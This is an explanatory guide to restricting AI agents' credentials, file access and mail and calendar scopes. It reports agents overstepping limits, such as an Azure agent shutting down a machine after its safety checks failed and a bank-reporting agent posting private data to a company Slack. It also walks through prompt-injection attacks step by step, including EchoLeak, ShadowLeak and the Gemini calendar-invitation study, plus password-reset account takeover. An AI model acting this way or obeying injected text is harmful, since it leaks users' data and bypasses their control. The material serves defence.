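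Ugochukwu (2026), in *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, argues that every token exchange should reduce the agent's authority. For example, an agent that summarises public documents doesn't need the right to change support tickets just because the agent that started it has that right. RFC 8693 makes this possible but doesn't require it. The authorisation server's rules determine whether the new token is narrower, and a badly configured server can issue a broader one.

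### Why an MCP server may not pass a token on

Suppose the consultant's assistant uses two remote MCP servers, one that manages her calendar and one that reads figures from invoices. If the same token worked at both, the company running the invoice server could use the token it received to read her calendar.

The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) bind each token to one server. When the agent program requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for. The authorisation server can then record that server as the token's audience, and every MCP server must reject tokens issued for a different server.

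The calendar MCP server then needs its own token from the calendar provider, because the rules forbid it to forward the assistant's. If the provider accepted forwarded tokens, the server's requests could appear in the provider's log as the assistant's, and the provider couldn't reliably apply separate limits to the two. Anyone who stole the token could also use it directly with the provider, avoiding the server's checks. A server that accepted tokens meant for other services would be open to the confused deputy problem, because it would act on a permission that nobody had granted for that purpose.

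These rules cover servers that the agent reaches over the web. For a local MCP server that the agent program starts and communicates with directly, the protocol recommends taking credentials from the environment instead. On a laptop, that often means an environment variable containing a key with no audience or expiry.

### Keeping the token away from the agent

A credential broker lets an agent use an account without holding its token. The agent asks for an action, such as fetching the messages in one mail folder. The broker checks the request against its rules, attaches the token and forwards the request to the mail provider. The agent receives only the messages. Anthropic bases its approach on the same principle, that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter.

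Azure SRE Agent originally kept its control software, the code written by the model and the credentials on one machine. Microsoft has since moved the model's code and tools into a small virtual machine and put the credentials outside it. Common programs such as git, which developers use to manage code, still request a credential in the usual way, but they now receive a handle, a piece of data that is useless by itself. When git sends the handle in a request, a proxy outside the virtual machine checks it and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential.

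Each handle works once, for the tool call that requested it, and only for the approved destination and operation. For example, a handle for saving changes to one code repository doesn't work for another repository on the same site. Without these limits, blocking unfamiliar destinations isn't enough, because the agent often has to reach the same sites to which a thief would send a stolen credential.

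Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about where the token goes. One listed step is to issue a short-lived token to the tool's process, but the same page later says that tool code never handles tokens directly. The second description matches the August post. If the first were accurate, malicious code in that process might be able to copy the token before it expired.

Claude Cowork keeps a session token inside its virtual machine. Malicious code there might be able to copy the token, but it has reduced permissions and expires quickly, so it is less useful to an attacker than the user's login, which stays in the host's keychain. Tokens for local MCP servers don't get this protection. Anthropic moved those servers out of the virtual machine and treats them like any other software the user installs.

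A broker also needs its own account or a separate machine. If it runs under the consultant's account alongside the agent, the agent may be able to read the broker's files or change its rules. Because the broker holds the tokens for every service the assistant uses, it becomes a more valuable target for attackers.

### Misuse through permitted requests

A broker stops the agent from stealing a token but doesn't stop it from making harmful requests that the broker's rules allow. Microsoft describes a failure in which Azure SRE Agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. On one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent, which had valid access throughout, found a similar case in its memory in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway.

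Secrets can also reach the agent as ordinary data. During another investigation, the agent found a password or key that a customer had left in a code repository. It repeated the secret in its report and stored it in its long-term memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool results before the model sees them. The documentation's claim that its design makes credential theft "structurally impossible" is too strong, at least for credentials that arrive this way. Similarly, a broker can hide the consultant's mail token but will still deliver a message containing a password-reset link if the assistant is allowed to read that message.

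In autumn 2026, a permitted request went wrong for Shane Mac, a technology founder, who described it on X and in Business Insider. He used Grok Bot, a product from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI that gives users a team of agents. His "CFO" agent had read-only access to his personal bank accounts and was to send him a monthly report. Heaton writes that Mac had told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of his company's Slack. His head of product thought he had meant to post the company's balance and wrote to tell him.

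Mac also wrote that the message appeared under his own name and listed his expenses in detail (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*). He had connected Slack to only one of his agents, but they all shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the agents' shared cloud computer. SpaceXAI had told customers about this computer in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) and said that the agents could sign in to their tools. However, according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*, the company had published no documentation on how the product handled delegated credentials.

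Read-only access to the bank prevented the agent from moving Mac's money, but did not limit where it could send what it read. A broker with one set of rules for all his agents would have let the Slack message through, while separate rules for each agent would have stopped it, because the CFO agent had no need for Slack. The same mistake can happen on a laptop if several agents take their tokens from one file.

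### Temporary elevation

Temporary elevation gives an agent an extra permission for one action or a short period, so its standing permissions can stay small. Ugochukwu gives the example of an agent that cancels an order and refunds the customer. The agent first gets a token that can only cancel that order. If the cancellation succeeds, it asks for a second token to issue the refund. It receives this token automatically if the refund is below a threshold such as $50. Above that, a person must approve the request first.

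Azure SRE Agent can temporarily use a user's access in a similar way. It first tries an operation with its own identity. If that identity lacks permission, the user sees the details and can approve the operation, which then runs with the user's credentials. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system doesn't keep those credentials afterwards.

This protects little if the agent already has broad standing permissions. Microsoft explains that if an administrator gives the agent the Contributor role over a group of resources, it can manage everything in that group, apart from certain blocked commands such as deletions. The agent will then rarely need to borrow anyone's access, and in autonomous mode it can use its own without asking.

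Expiry times restrict agents less than they restrict people. In ten minutes a person might make a few changes, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a one-minute token with the same permissions would have allowed it. A short lifetime is a good defence against forgotten tokens, while a single-use token also limits what an agent can do during the task.

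The consultant has fewer options because consumer mail and calendar services rarely offer permissions that expire after one action. She can grant the assistant write access to move a week of appointments, then withdraw it when the job is finished.

### What still works after access is withdrawn

When the consultant withdraws her consent, the mail provider should stop accepting the refresh token, so the assistant can't get new access tokens. The access token it already has may keep working. Some services look up each token in a central record and can reject it at once. Others check only the signature and expiry time, which is faster but doesn't detect the withdrawal. If she withdrew consent at 10:43, a calendar service like this would accept the example token above for another seven minutes. An ordinary access token might keep working for most of an hour.

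To end an agent's access reliably, a user has to withdraw her consent. Deleting the agent program leaves its tokens valid, and providers differ in which applications' tokens they cancel when a password changes. She also has to cancel any separate key or password she created for the agent.

Some connections pass through a third company. Truthifi, a service that lets AI assistants such as Grok read bank data, lists a separate way to withdraw access at each stage. Removing the Truthifi connector from Grok stops Grok from trying to use it. Revoking Grok's access at Truthifi makes Truthifi refuse Grok's requests, but Truthifi can still read the bank account until the customer also revokes its access at the bank. After the Slack message, Mac disconnected everything, including his Google account, calendars, banking and payments.

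Withdrawing an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already done. Files it copied remain wherever it sent them. If a hijacked assistant created a rule that forwards the consultant's mail to an attacker, the provider will keep applying that rule because it belongs to her mailbox and doesn't depend on the token.

When she practises shutting the assistant down, she should check its access a minute after she withdraws consent and again the next day. If it can still read her mail after a minute, it may be using an unexpired token. If it can fetch new messages the next day, it almost certainly has another credential that she has not found.

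## Which files and folders the agent may read or change

A forgotten password in an old backup script endangers the consultant only if her assistant can open the script. File permissions determine whether it can, and they also limit how much of her work the assistant can damage by mistake.

### Reading, creating, overwriting and deleting

Many programs offer a choice between "read" and "write" access to a folder. Write access usually includes creating, overwriting and deleting files, which can do different kinds of harm.

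Letting an agent read files exposes the information in them. If the model runs on a provider's servers, whatever the agent reads for it leaves the laptop. A hijacked agent can also send that text to anyone it can contact, and the leak can't be undone.

An agent that can create files could do harm by putting a forged invoice among the real ones, or by saving a script in a folder whose contents the computer runs at login.

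Overwriting destroys the old contents and leaves a file with the same name, so the owner may not notice for months. If a hijacked assistant changed the bank account number on the consultant's invoice template, her clients would pay a thief until one of them asked about it. Deletion is easier to spot, but a command such as `rm` removes a file directly, whereas a file deleted on the desktop usually goes to the trash first.

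Operating systems differ in how they separate these actions. Under the basic permissions on macOS and Linux, whether an agent can delete a file depends on the permissions of the folder that contains it. An agent that may write in a folder can therefore usually delete a file it isn't allowed to edit, then create another under the same name. Windows has a separate permission for deletion, as do the more detailed access control lists on macOS. Withholding the deletion permission can break ordinary software, because many programs save a document by writing a new copy and replacing the old one.

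### Blocking listed secrets or allowing listed folders

An owner can let the agent read everything except a list of secrets (a blocklist) or only the folders on a list (an allowlist). With a blocklist, the agent can read any secret file that nobody listed, such as a new one that a program saves somewhere unexpected. An allowlist usually protects that new file, because the agent can read it only if it is in an allowed folder.

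A blocklist works only if its author knows where all the secrets are. In November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported finding passwords in Claude Code's project settings files, which few people would think to list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before it runs certain commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the command as a rule in a settings file in the project folder. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) explains that the rule is an exact copy of the command, so if the command contains a database password, the file will too.

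Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public code repositories. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that 1,379 of them were in 1,122 settings files, about 1% of the 104,185 that Apiiro examined. The rest were in the repositories' history, shared settings and saved chats with agents, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Apiiro didn't test the secrets, so some may no longer work. The head of Claude Code said that Anthropic was considering a way to strip secrets from saved commands. For now, a user who has blocked access to her key files may still have a readable password in a file that records her approvals.

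Some sensitive files contain no passwords. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A blocklist of credentials would not have covered those screenshots, and would not cover the consultant's contracts or tax returns.

The main argument for a blocklist is convenience. A coding agent uses tools and libraries from all over the disk, and an allowlist that omits one causes errors that somebody has to trace. In *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, the software firm makandra blocks the whole home folder, then has to re-allow the current project and the folders that hold its Ruby and JavaScript tools. A clerical assistant needs far fewer folders, so an allowlist is much less work for the consultant.

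### The Copilot CLI test

An allowlist doesn't protect a secret stored in an allowed folder. Claude Code's settings file is one example, since it sits in the project the agent is working on. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes another, from a test by the security firm Adversa AI of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The researchers had the agent read a single web page in a mode that doesn't stop for approval. The contents of a production secrets file, the kind that holds passwords and keys for a live system, reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

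One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused it. Users who let Copilot choose the model don't know which one they are using. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability because, in its view, the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

GitHub is right that the user chose the page, but reading web pages is a normal part of the job, and a person can't easily see what on a page is meant for an agent. Adversa sells AI security, and its test on prepared material is little evidence of how often such attacks happen. The test does show that the secret's location mattered a great deal. Projects often keep this kind of file in their own folder, where an allowlist would have let the agent read it. Heaton recommends keeping production secrets off developers' machines. If that isn't possible, the owner needs an allowlist for folders and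 a blocklist for particular files inside them.

GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced in September that both products now apply administrators' lists of excluded files. The feature is for Business and Enterprise customers, so a self-employed person on an individual plan doesn't have it.

### What current products allow

The products differ most in what they let an agent read. The first row below describes Claude Code's sandbox as Anthropic documented it in October 2026. The row for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (April 2026).

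| Product | What the agent can read | What it can change | Finer control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, commands in the sandbox | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | The working folder, folders the user adds and a temporary folder | Blocked paths, or one setting that hides the user's files outside the working folders |
| Codex CLI in read-only mode | Files across the disk | Nothing | Patterns for files it may not read |
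| Claude Cowork | The folder the user selects | Depends on the mode | Read-only, read-write, or read-write-no-delete |
| Windows agent accounts (preview) | Six personal folders after consent, and anything open to all accounts | The same six folders | Always allow, ask every time or never allow, for each agent |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't run directly on Windows. It restricts shell commands, including those that print a file, but not Claude's built-in file tools, which follow separate permission rules. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. If the consultant blocked her tax folder only in the sandbox settings, a built-in file tool might still open it.

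Claude Code has no ready-made list of credential files to block, so users have to write their own. They can also turn the default around. An example in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* blocks the home folder and re-allows the current project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

`~/` stands for the home folder. The full stop stands for the project only if the user saves this in the project's settings. In her personal settings file, it stands for Claude Code's configuration folder, so the project stays blocked. The simplest way to catch such errors is to put a harmless file in a blocked folder and ask the agent to open it, first with the file tool and then with a command.

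Cowork uses an allowlist, so code that the agent runs can access only two folders on the computer: the one the user selected and Cowork's own configuration folder. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised agent could still damage files in the selected folder, and the three modes reduce that risk to different degrees. Read-only mode is enough for questions about existing documents. The no-delete mode suits filing, although a ban on deletion alone doesn't stop an agent from replacing a contract with an empty file of the same name. None of the modes restricts local MCP servers, which run outside the virtual machine.

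Windows offers the least choice. In December 2025, Microsoft changed its preview so that Windows asks for consent before an agent opens the user's personal folders. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can answer differently for each agent, but as Windows Latest pointed out, each answer applies to all six folders. Consent also covers both reading and writing. To let an agent read one PDF in Downloads, the user must therefore let it change everything in Documents. In June 2026, Microsoft's support page still listed no way to choose between folders.

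### How a symbolic link defeats a path check

Any limit on folders depends on correctly identifying which folder a file is in. Symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another location, make this harder because a program that opens one gets whatever is at that location.

Suppose the agent program lets the assistant read only inside `/Users/consultant/Invoices`. That folder contains a link called `archive`, which points to `/Users/consultant/Clients`. The consultant may have made the link herself years ago, or it may have come out of a compressed attachment. The model then asks for this file:

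`/Users/consultant/Invoices/archive/contract.pdf`

A careless program compares only the text of the requested path with the allowed folder. The path begins with `/Users/consultant/Invoices/`, so the program approves the request and passes it to the kernel. The kernel then follows the symbolic link in the path and opens `/Users/consultant/Clients/contract.pdf`, which is outside the allowed folder and which the program never checked.

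Anthropic lists this as a trap in building Cowork and says that a program must resolve links before it validates the path. In full, a sound check goes like this:

1. Follow every link in the requested path, and work out every `..`, which means "the folder above". Here the result is `/Users/consultant/Clients/contract.pdf`.
2. Resolve the allowed folder in the same way, in case it is a link too.
3. Compare the two results one folder name at a time. Comparing them as plain text would wrongly admit `/Users/consultant/Invoices-old`, which begins with the same characters.
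4. Refuse the request if the file is outside the allowed folder. Otherwise, open the resolved path and not the one the model supplied.

A file that doesn't exist yet has nothing to resolve, so the program has to resolve the folder that will contain it.

Even when the steps run in the correct order, another process could replace a folder with a link between steps 3 and 4. On Linux, the program can prevent this by having the kernel open the file and refuse any link that leads out of the allowed folder. Hard links are a separate problem because they give one file two ordinary names. There is no pointer to follow, so the check can't detect that the file also has a name elsewhere.

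A separate account for the agent is a useful second barrier, because the kernel checks that account's rights even if a link gets past the agent program's own checks.

Links can cause a blocklist to miss files it should protect. For example, some developers make `~/.claude`, the folder with Claude Code's settings, a link to a folder elsewhere. If a rule blocked only the link's path, the agent could still change the real files. On macOS, Anthropic's sandbox therefore blocks the real location as well.

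### Files to keep out of reach

Some files should stay unreadable even if the owner later gives the agent more folders:

- **Keys and tokens.** These include SSH keys, which log the user in to other computers, cloud credentials, and the `.env` files in which many projects keep passwords. Daniel Vaughan cites research by Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, showing that coding agents routinely inherit access to all three.
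- **Browser profiles.** A browser keeps its history, saved passwords and cookies in a profile folder. Some of those cookies keep the user signed in, so a thief who can use them may need neither her password nor the code sent to her phone.
- **Password stores.** An agent has no reason to open a password manager's vault or the system keychain's files. The same goes for the spreadsheet of passwords that many people exported once and forgot.
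- **Command history and backups.** A terminal's history can include passwords typed as part of commands, and a backup of the home folder contains copies of everything above.

Other files need protection from changes because other programs run or trust them later. Shell start-up files, such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`, contain commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that could add a command to one of these files could make it run later with the user's full access, outside any sandbox. Folders that hold programs set to start at login carry the same risk.

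The agent's own settings are the most important files to protect, because they contain its permission rules and the list of MCP servers it starts. Anthropic's sandbox blocks commands from changing Claude Code's settings, even inside the working folder. It also protects shell start-up files there and the scripts that git runs automatically. Users can't exempt an individual path from this protection without turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions. People who run a self-hosted agent usually have to protect its settings themselves, by keeping them in a folder that belongs to another account.

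### Losing files without a delete command

Agents can also destroy files that they had good reason to change. Benj Edwards described one such case in *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes* (Ars Technica, 2025). A product manager was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on a Windows computer and asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had succeeded.

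When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it renames the file to the missing folder's name. Each file the agent moved therefore got the same name and replaced the one before it, until the agent had overwritten nearly everything it was supposed to move.

No attacker was involved, and the agent never issued a delete command, so a rule that blocked only delete commands would not have helped. Claude Code has a safeguard of this type. Even when it approves other sandboxed commands automatically, it requires separate permission for `rm` commands on critical locations, such as the home folder. That could stop the worst single command, but not a series of ordinary moves. The case dates from July 2025. Newer models are better at checking whether a step worked, but they still make mistakes, and an agent that reorganises files needs permission to move them.

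### Snapshots and version history

If a job requires write access, the remaining protection is the ability to restore files to an earlier state. A snapshot records the state of a disk at one moment. In the most common design, taking a snapshot copies almost no data. When a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new data elsewhere on the disk and keeps the old data as long as the snapshot exists. Many cloud storage services provide version history, which keeps earlier copies of individual files as they change.

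The two methods cover different losses. With hourly snapshots, the consultant would lose at most about an hour of changes to a file that existed when the last snapshot ran. But if the assistant saved an invoice at 10:10 and deleted it at 10:40, no snapshot taken on the hour would contain it. A service that keeps every version might have a copy, if it had uploaded the file before the deletion.

Neither method protects files indefinitely. Services commonly keep old versions for about a month, which is long enough to notice a missing folder but perhaps not an altered account number that nobody reads until the next tax return. Synchronisation without version history offers no protection, because it copies deletions to every device.

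The agent must also be unable to delete the backups. PocketOS lost its recent backups along with its production data because one command could remove both. A backup disk has the same weakness if it stays plugged in and the agent's account can write to it.

### Folder permissions for the consultant's assistant

Of the assistant's three jobs, only saving invoices requires access to the consultant's own files. Sorting mail and proposing meeting times use online services. She can therefore start with no access to her personal files and add these folders for the assistant's separate account:

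| Location | Read | Create | Overwrite | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New invoices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checked invoices | No | No | No | No |
| Her instructions and list of known suppliers | Yes | No | No | No |
| A temporary folder for unfinished work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant's settings | Yes | No | No | No |
| The rest of her files | No | No | No | No |

Folder settings alone may not enforce the first row, because the account that creates a file normally becomes its owner, and an owner can usually change the file afterwards. The tool that saves attachments should refuse any file name that already exists, but this stops the assistant from changing existing files only if it has no other way to write in the folder, such as a shell command.

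She can limit the exposure by checking new invoices every day or two. After checking each one, she should copy it into the folder for checked invoices and delete the original. Moving it is less safe because a moved file can keep its old owner and permissions, while the copy belongs to her. Her backup program should run under her own account and save both invoice folders to a place the assistant's account can't reach.

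Setting this up outside her home folder is easier, because the assistant's account then never needs to pass through it. If she used Cowork instead, she could select only the folder for new invoices and choose the no-delete mode. With an agent in the Windows preview, she could answer "Never allow" for the six personal folders and put new invoices in a folder shared with the agent's account. She should avoid the computer's public folder for this, because every other account and agent on the machine may be able to read it.

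## How email and calendar permissions are scoped

The consultant's messages and appointments are on her mail provider's servers, so the folder permissions on her laptop don't protect them. The scopes attached to the assistant's token limit what it can do there. Google and Microsoft divide the same actions into scopes differently, so an agent that can only write drafts with one provider may be able to send mail with the other.

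### The main scopes

Programs access Microsoft mail and calendars through the Microsoft Graph interface, where scopes are called permissions. The mail scopes below come from Google's and Microsoft's current documentation. The Microsoft rows describe delegated access for one signed-in user.

| Service | Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, including senders and subject lines, but not the text |
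| Gmail | `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and settings |
| Gmail | `gmail.send` | Send mail, but not read it |
| Gmail | `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail |
| Gmail | `gmail.modify` | Read, label, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently |
| Gmail | `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters |
| Gmail | Full access | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail |
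| Graph | `Mail.ReadBasic` | See senders, subject lines and similar details, but not the text or attachments |
| Graph | `Mail.Read` | Read the whole mailbox |
| Graph | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Read, create, change and delete messages, but not send them |
| Graph | `Mail.Send` | Send mail |
| Graph | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | Change mailbox settings |

An agent that connects to Gmail through IMAP or SMTP, as ordinary mail programs do, needs the full-access scope, according to Google.

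Google reviews developers more strictly if they request `gmail.readonly` than if they request `gmail.send`. It evidently considers reading a whole mailbox more dangerous than sending from it.

A program with permission to change mailbox settings can do lasting damage. With `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`, it can create a rule that forwards incoming mail, even though the permission doesn't allow it to send mail. A Gmail filter can forward mail only to an address the user has already verified, but it can delete security warnings as they arrive.

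The calendar scopes follow the same pattern. The Google rows come from Google's scope list for Calendar.

| Service | Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar | `calendar.freebusy` | See when the user is free or busy |
| Google Calendar | `calendar.events.readonly` | Read events on all the user's calendars |
| Google Calendar | `calendar.events.owned` | Read, create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns |
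| Google Calendar | `calendar.events` | Read and change events on all the user's calendars |
| Google Calendar | `calendar` | Do all of this, and share or permanently delete whole calendars |
| Graph | `Calendars.ReadBasic` | Read events without their descriptions or attachments |
| Graph | `Calendars.Read` | Read events in full |
| Graph | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | Read, create, change and delete events |

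Graph has no calendar permission for free and busy times alone. Even `Calendars.ReadBasic` shows the titles of meetings.

### Whether an agent can draft without sending

Many people want an assistant that writes replies but leaves the sending to them. Microsoft's permissions can enforce this. A program with `Mail.ReadWrite` can save a draft but needs `Mail.Send` to send it. If the program's token lacks `Mail.Send`, Microsoft will refuse to send the message whatever the model does. However, the program can still delete mail, because `Mail.ReadWrite` allows it.

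Gmail has no scope that lets an agent write drafts but not send them. Google describes `gmail.compose` as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails", and every other scope that covers writing drafts also covers sending. Some set-up guides get this wrong. For example, Verdent, a software company, recommends `gmail.compose` for creating drafts without sending, although the same guide says the scope also allows sending.

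An assistant that sorts a Gmail inbox holds a token that can also send mail, even if it never has to write any. To put a label on a message, a program needs the `gmail.modify` scope, which includes sending. The `gmail.labels` scope only lets a program manage the list of labels.

If an agent can't send email only because it has no tool for sending, adding one can let it send without any new permission. Google's own MCP server for Gmail is an example. In July 2026, none of its ten tools could send, according to *Gmail MCP Server*, a guide from Drag, a company that sells Gmail software. But its tokens already included the `gmail.compose` scope, which permits sending. Google's current documentation, *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, lists tools for sending, replying, forwarding and creating filters. A token issued in July would already have permitted sending.

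The server now asks the user to approve sensitive actions such as sending email. For agent programs that can't display approval requests, Google provides a second address with only the tools that don't need approval. A program that holds the token could probably bypass both the approval step and the tool limit by calling Gmail directly, because Google's setup also enables the regular Gmail API.

Microsoft's separation of permissions helps only if the connector between the agent and the mailbox keeps them separate. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook*, a set-up guide for one connector, tells users to add `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` together, along with permission to change calendars. The consultant should read the consent screen and choose another connector if this one requests more permissions than the job needs.

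### Limits that no scope offers

Neither provider has a scope that would let the consultant restrict her assistant to reading only one supplier's messages, only mail under the label "Invoices", or only mail from the last seven days.

Microsoft builds its permission names from a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. In `Mail.Read.Shared`, the constraint `Shared` extends access to mailboxes that other people have shared with the user. The mail constraints determine whose mailboxes a program can open, but none limits access to messages by sender or date. `MailboxFolder.Read` covers all the user's folders and can't be limited to one. No version of `Mail.Send` restricts a program to emailing existing clients.

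As a partial exception, some of Google's scopes for Gmail add-ons cover only the message the user has open. They suit a button that summarises the current message, but not an assistant that collects invoices overnight.

Finer permissions are technically possible. Microsoft has a permission that covers only selected items in lists in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, but it has nothing similar for mail. Software that automatically chooses scopes for each task can't provide a finer mail permission, because it can choose only from the scopes the provider offers.

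An agent program can add its own search filter so that the model receives only certain messages, for example one supplier's recent emails, but the access token still covers the whole mailbox. The filter doesn't apply to commands the model runs with the token, or to other tools the user installs that use it.

### How mailbox access opens other accounts

Most online services let a customer reset a forgotten password by email. An attacker who controls the consultant's assistant can request a reset for her account at her accounting service. The assistant reads the service's email and passes the reset link to the attacker, who sets a new password. Some services also email sign-in links or one-time codes, so the mailbox may receive both the password reset link and the link or code used for the second check meant to protect the account.

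The attacker needs only read access to the mailbox and some way to get the password reset link out. Reset links often expire within an hour, but an assistant that checks for new mail every few minutes is fast enough. If the assistant can also delete messages, it can remove the warning that the password has changed.

Scopes that hide message bodies protect password-reset links but not necessarily verification codes. Many services put the code in the subject line, which both `gmail.metadata` and `Mail.ReadBasic` expose.

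The most reliable protection is to keep account recovery messages out of the mailbox the assistant can read. The consultant can have her important accounts send them to a different address. She can also replace emailed codes with an authenticator app or a physical security key.

### How a calendar invitation carries a message

A calendar event can have guests, a title and a long description. When a program adds guests through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft emails them an invitation. Google lets the program choose whether to email guests, but the event may appear in their calendars even if it doesn't send an email.

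An assistant that can write to a calendar can therefore also send text to strangers. A hijacked assistant with `Calendars.ReadWrite` but no mail permissions could copy a confidential appointment into the description of a new event and invite the attacker. It could also invite the consultant's clients to an event that contains false bank details. The invitation would come from her account, so the clients would have good reason to trust it.

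Advice on least privilege can overlook that an agent allowed to create calendar events can contact people by sending invitations. Nylas, which connects software to mail and calendar accounts, recommends that a scheduling agent be able to read the calendar and create events, with "no email access". To propose meeting times, though, an agent only needs to see when the user is free. The user can create the event once the other person has accepted a time.

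### EchoLeak

A mail assistant can leak data even if it has no permission to send anything. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read an employee's mail and files but couldn't send email by itself. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending the employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

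Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public information:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot but reads like a normal business request. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't detect it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
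3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains text from the documents. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers but misses this one, because it uses a less common format.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. It would normally block an unknown site, but it trusts a Microsoft Teams service that can fetch pages from elsewhere. The request goes through that service and delivers the text to the attacker.

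The employee doesn't have to click anything and sees, at most, a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

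*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant retrieve sensitive messages and hide their contents in a link. The victim had to click that link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak was more serious because it needed no click. Reddy and Gujral understate the earlier evidence when they suggest that prompt injection was largely a theoretical danger before EchoLeak.

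Among other defences, Reddy and Gujral propose keeping mail from outsiders out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. This would have kept the attacker's email from reaching the model alongside the confidential documents. They didn't reproduce the attack or test this defence. It would suit a large company better than the consultant, because nearly all her mail comes from outsiders.

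ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT, affected a research agent that users could connect to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports no campaign against real users.

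### The calendar-invitation study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through meeting invitations, emails and shared documents, using only their own accounts. In most of the tests, the attacker put instructions for Gemini in the title of an invitation and needed only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address.

The attack began when the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as what meetings she had that week. Gemini's calendar component read the meeting titles and passed them to the main model, which treated the title written by the attacker as an instruction. Google had designed the system so that one component couldn't start another. The researchers got around this by giving the instruction to the main model, which could start any component. They often delayed the harmful action until the user said something like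 "thanks".

A calendar entry could control tools unrelated to calendars. The researchers used invitations to turn on a boiler, open windows and stream video of the user through Zoom. They also sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server through the phone's browser, and used an email to leak the subject line of another message. In one test, Gemini deleted a calendar event. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion but not the leaks.

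The study describes 14 scenarios and rates their risk with a method adapted from the car industry. Ten of the 14 (71%) are rated high or above. The study's headline figure is 73%, apparently because it counts the Zoom attack twice. The researchers relied on their own judgement for the ratings and didn't demonstrate every scenario. For disinformation, they cite someone else's earlier demonstration, and they describe a self-spreading email worm only as a possible extension of their work.

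Nassi and colleagues informed Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter checks on web addresses and better detection of injected instructions. The researchers estimate that the defences they propose would reduce all the risks to medium or lower, but they don't base this estimate on new attacks on Google's repaired system. The tests used models that are now far out of date, so the results are poor evidence of how easily someone could hijack Gemini today.

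Assistants read event titles that strangers wrote. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. The last setting keeps a stranger's invitation out of the calendar, although the email still reaches the inbox. The known-sender setting doesn't stop an attack from an acquaintance or a client's hijacked account.

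### Access to every mailbox in an organisation

Microsoft supports delegated access, in which a user consents to a program's access to her own data, and app-only access, in which the program uses its own identity and no user is signed in. The same permission names cover far more under app-only access. Delegated `Mail.Read` covers one user's mailbox, while the application version covers every mailbox in the organisation. The application version of `Mail.Send` lets a program send mail as anyone in the organisation.

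An administrator must approve the application versions of these mail permissions, but users can often approve the delegated versions themselves. Google's equivalent of the application permissions, domain-wide delegation, also requires an administrator.

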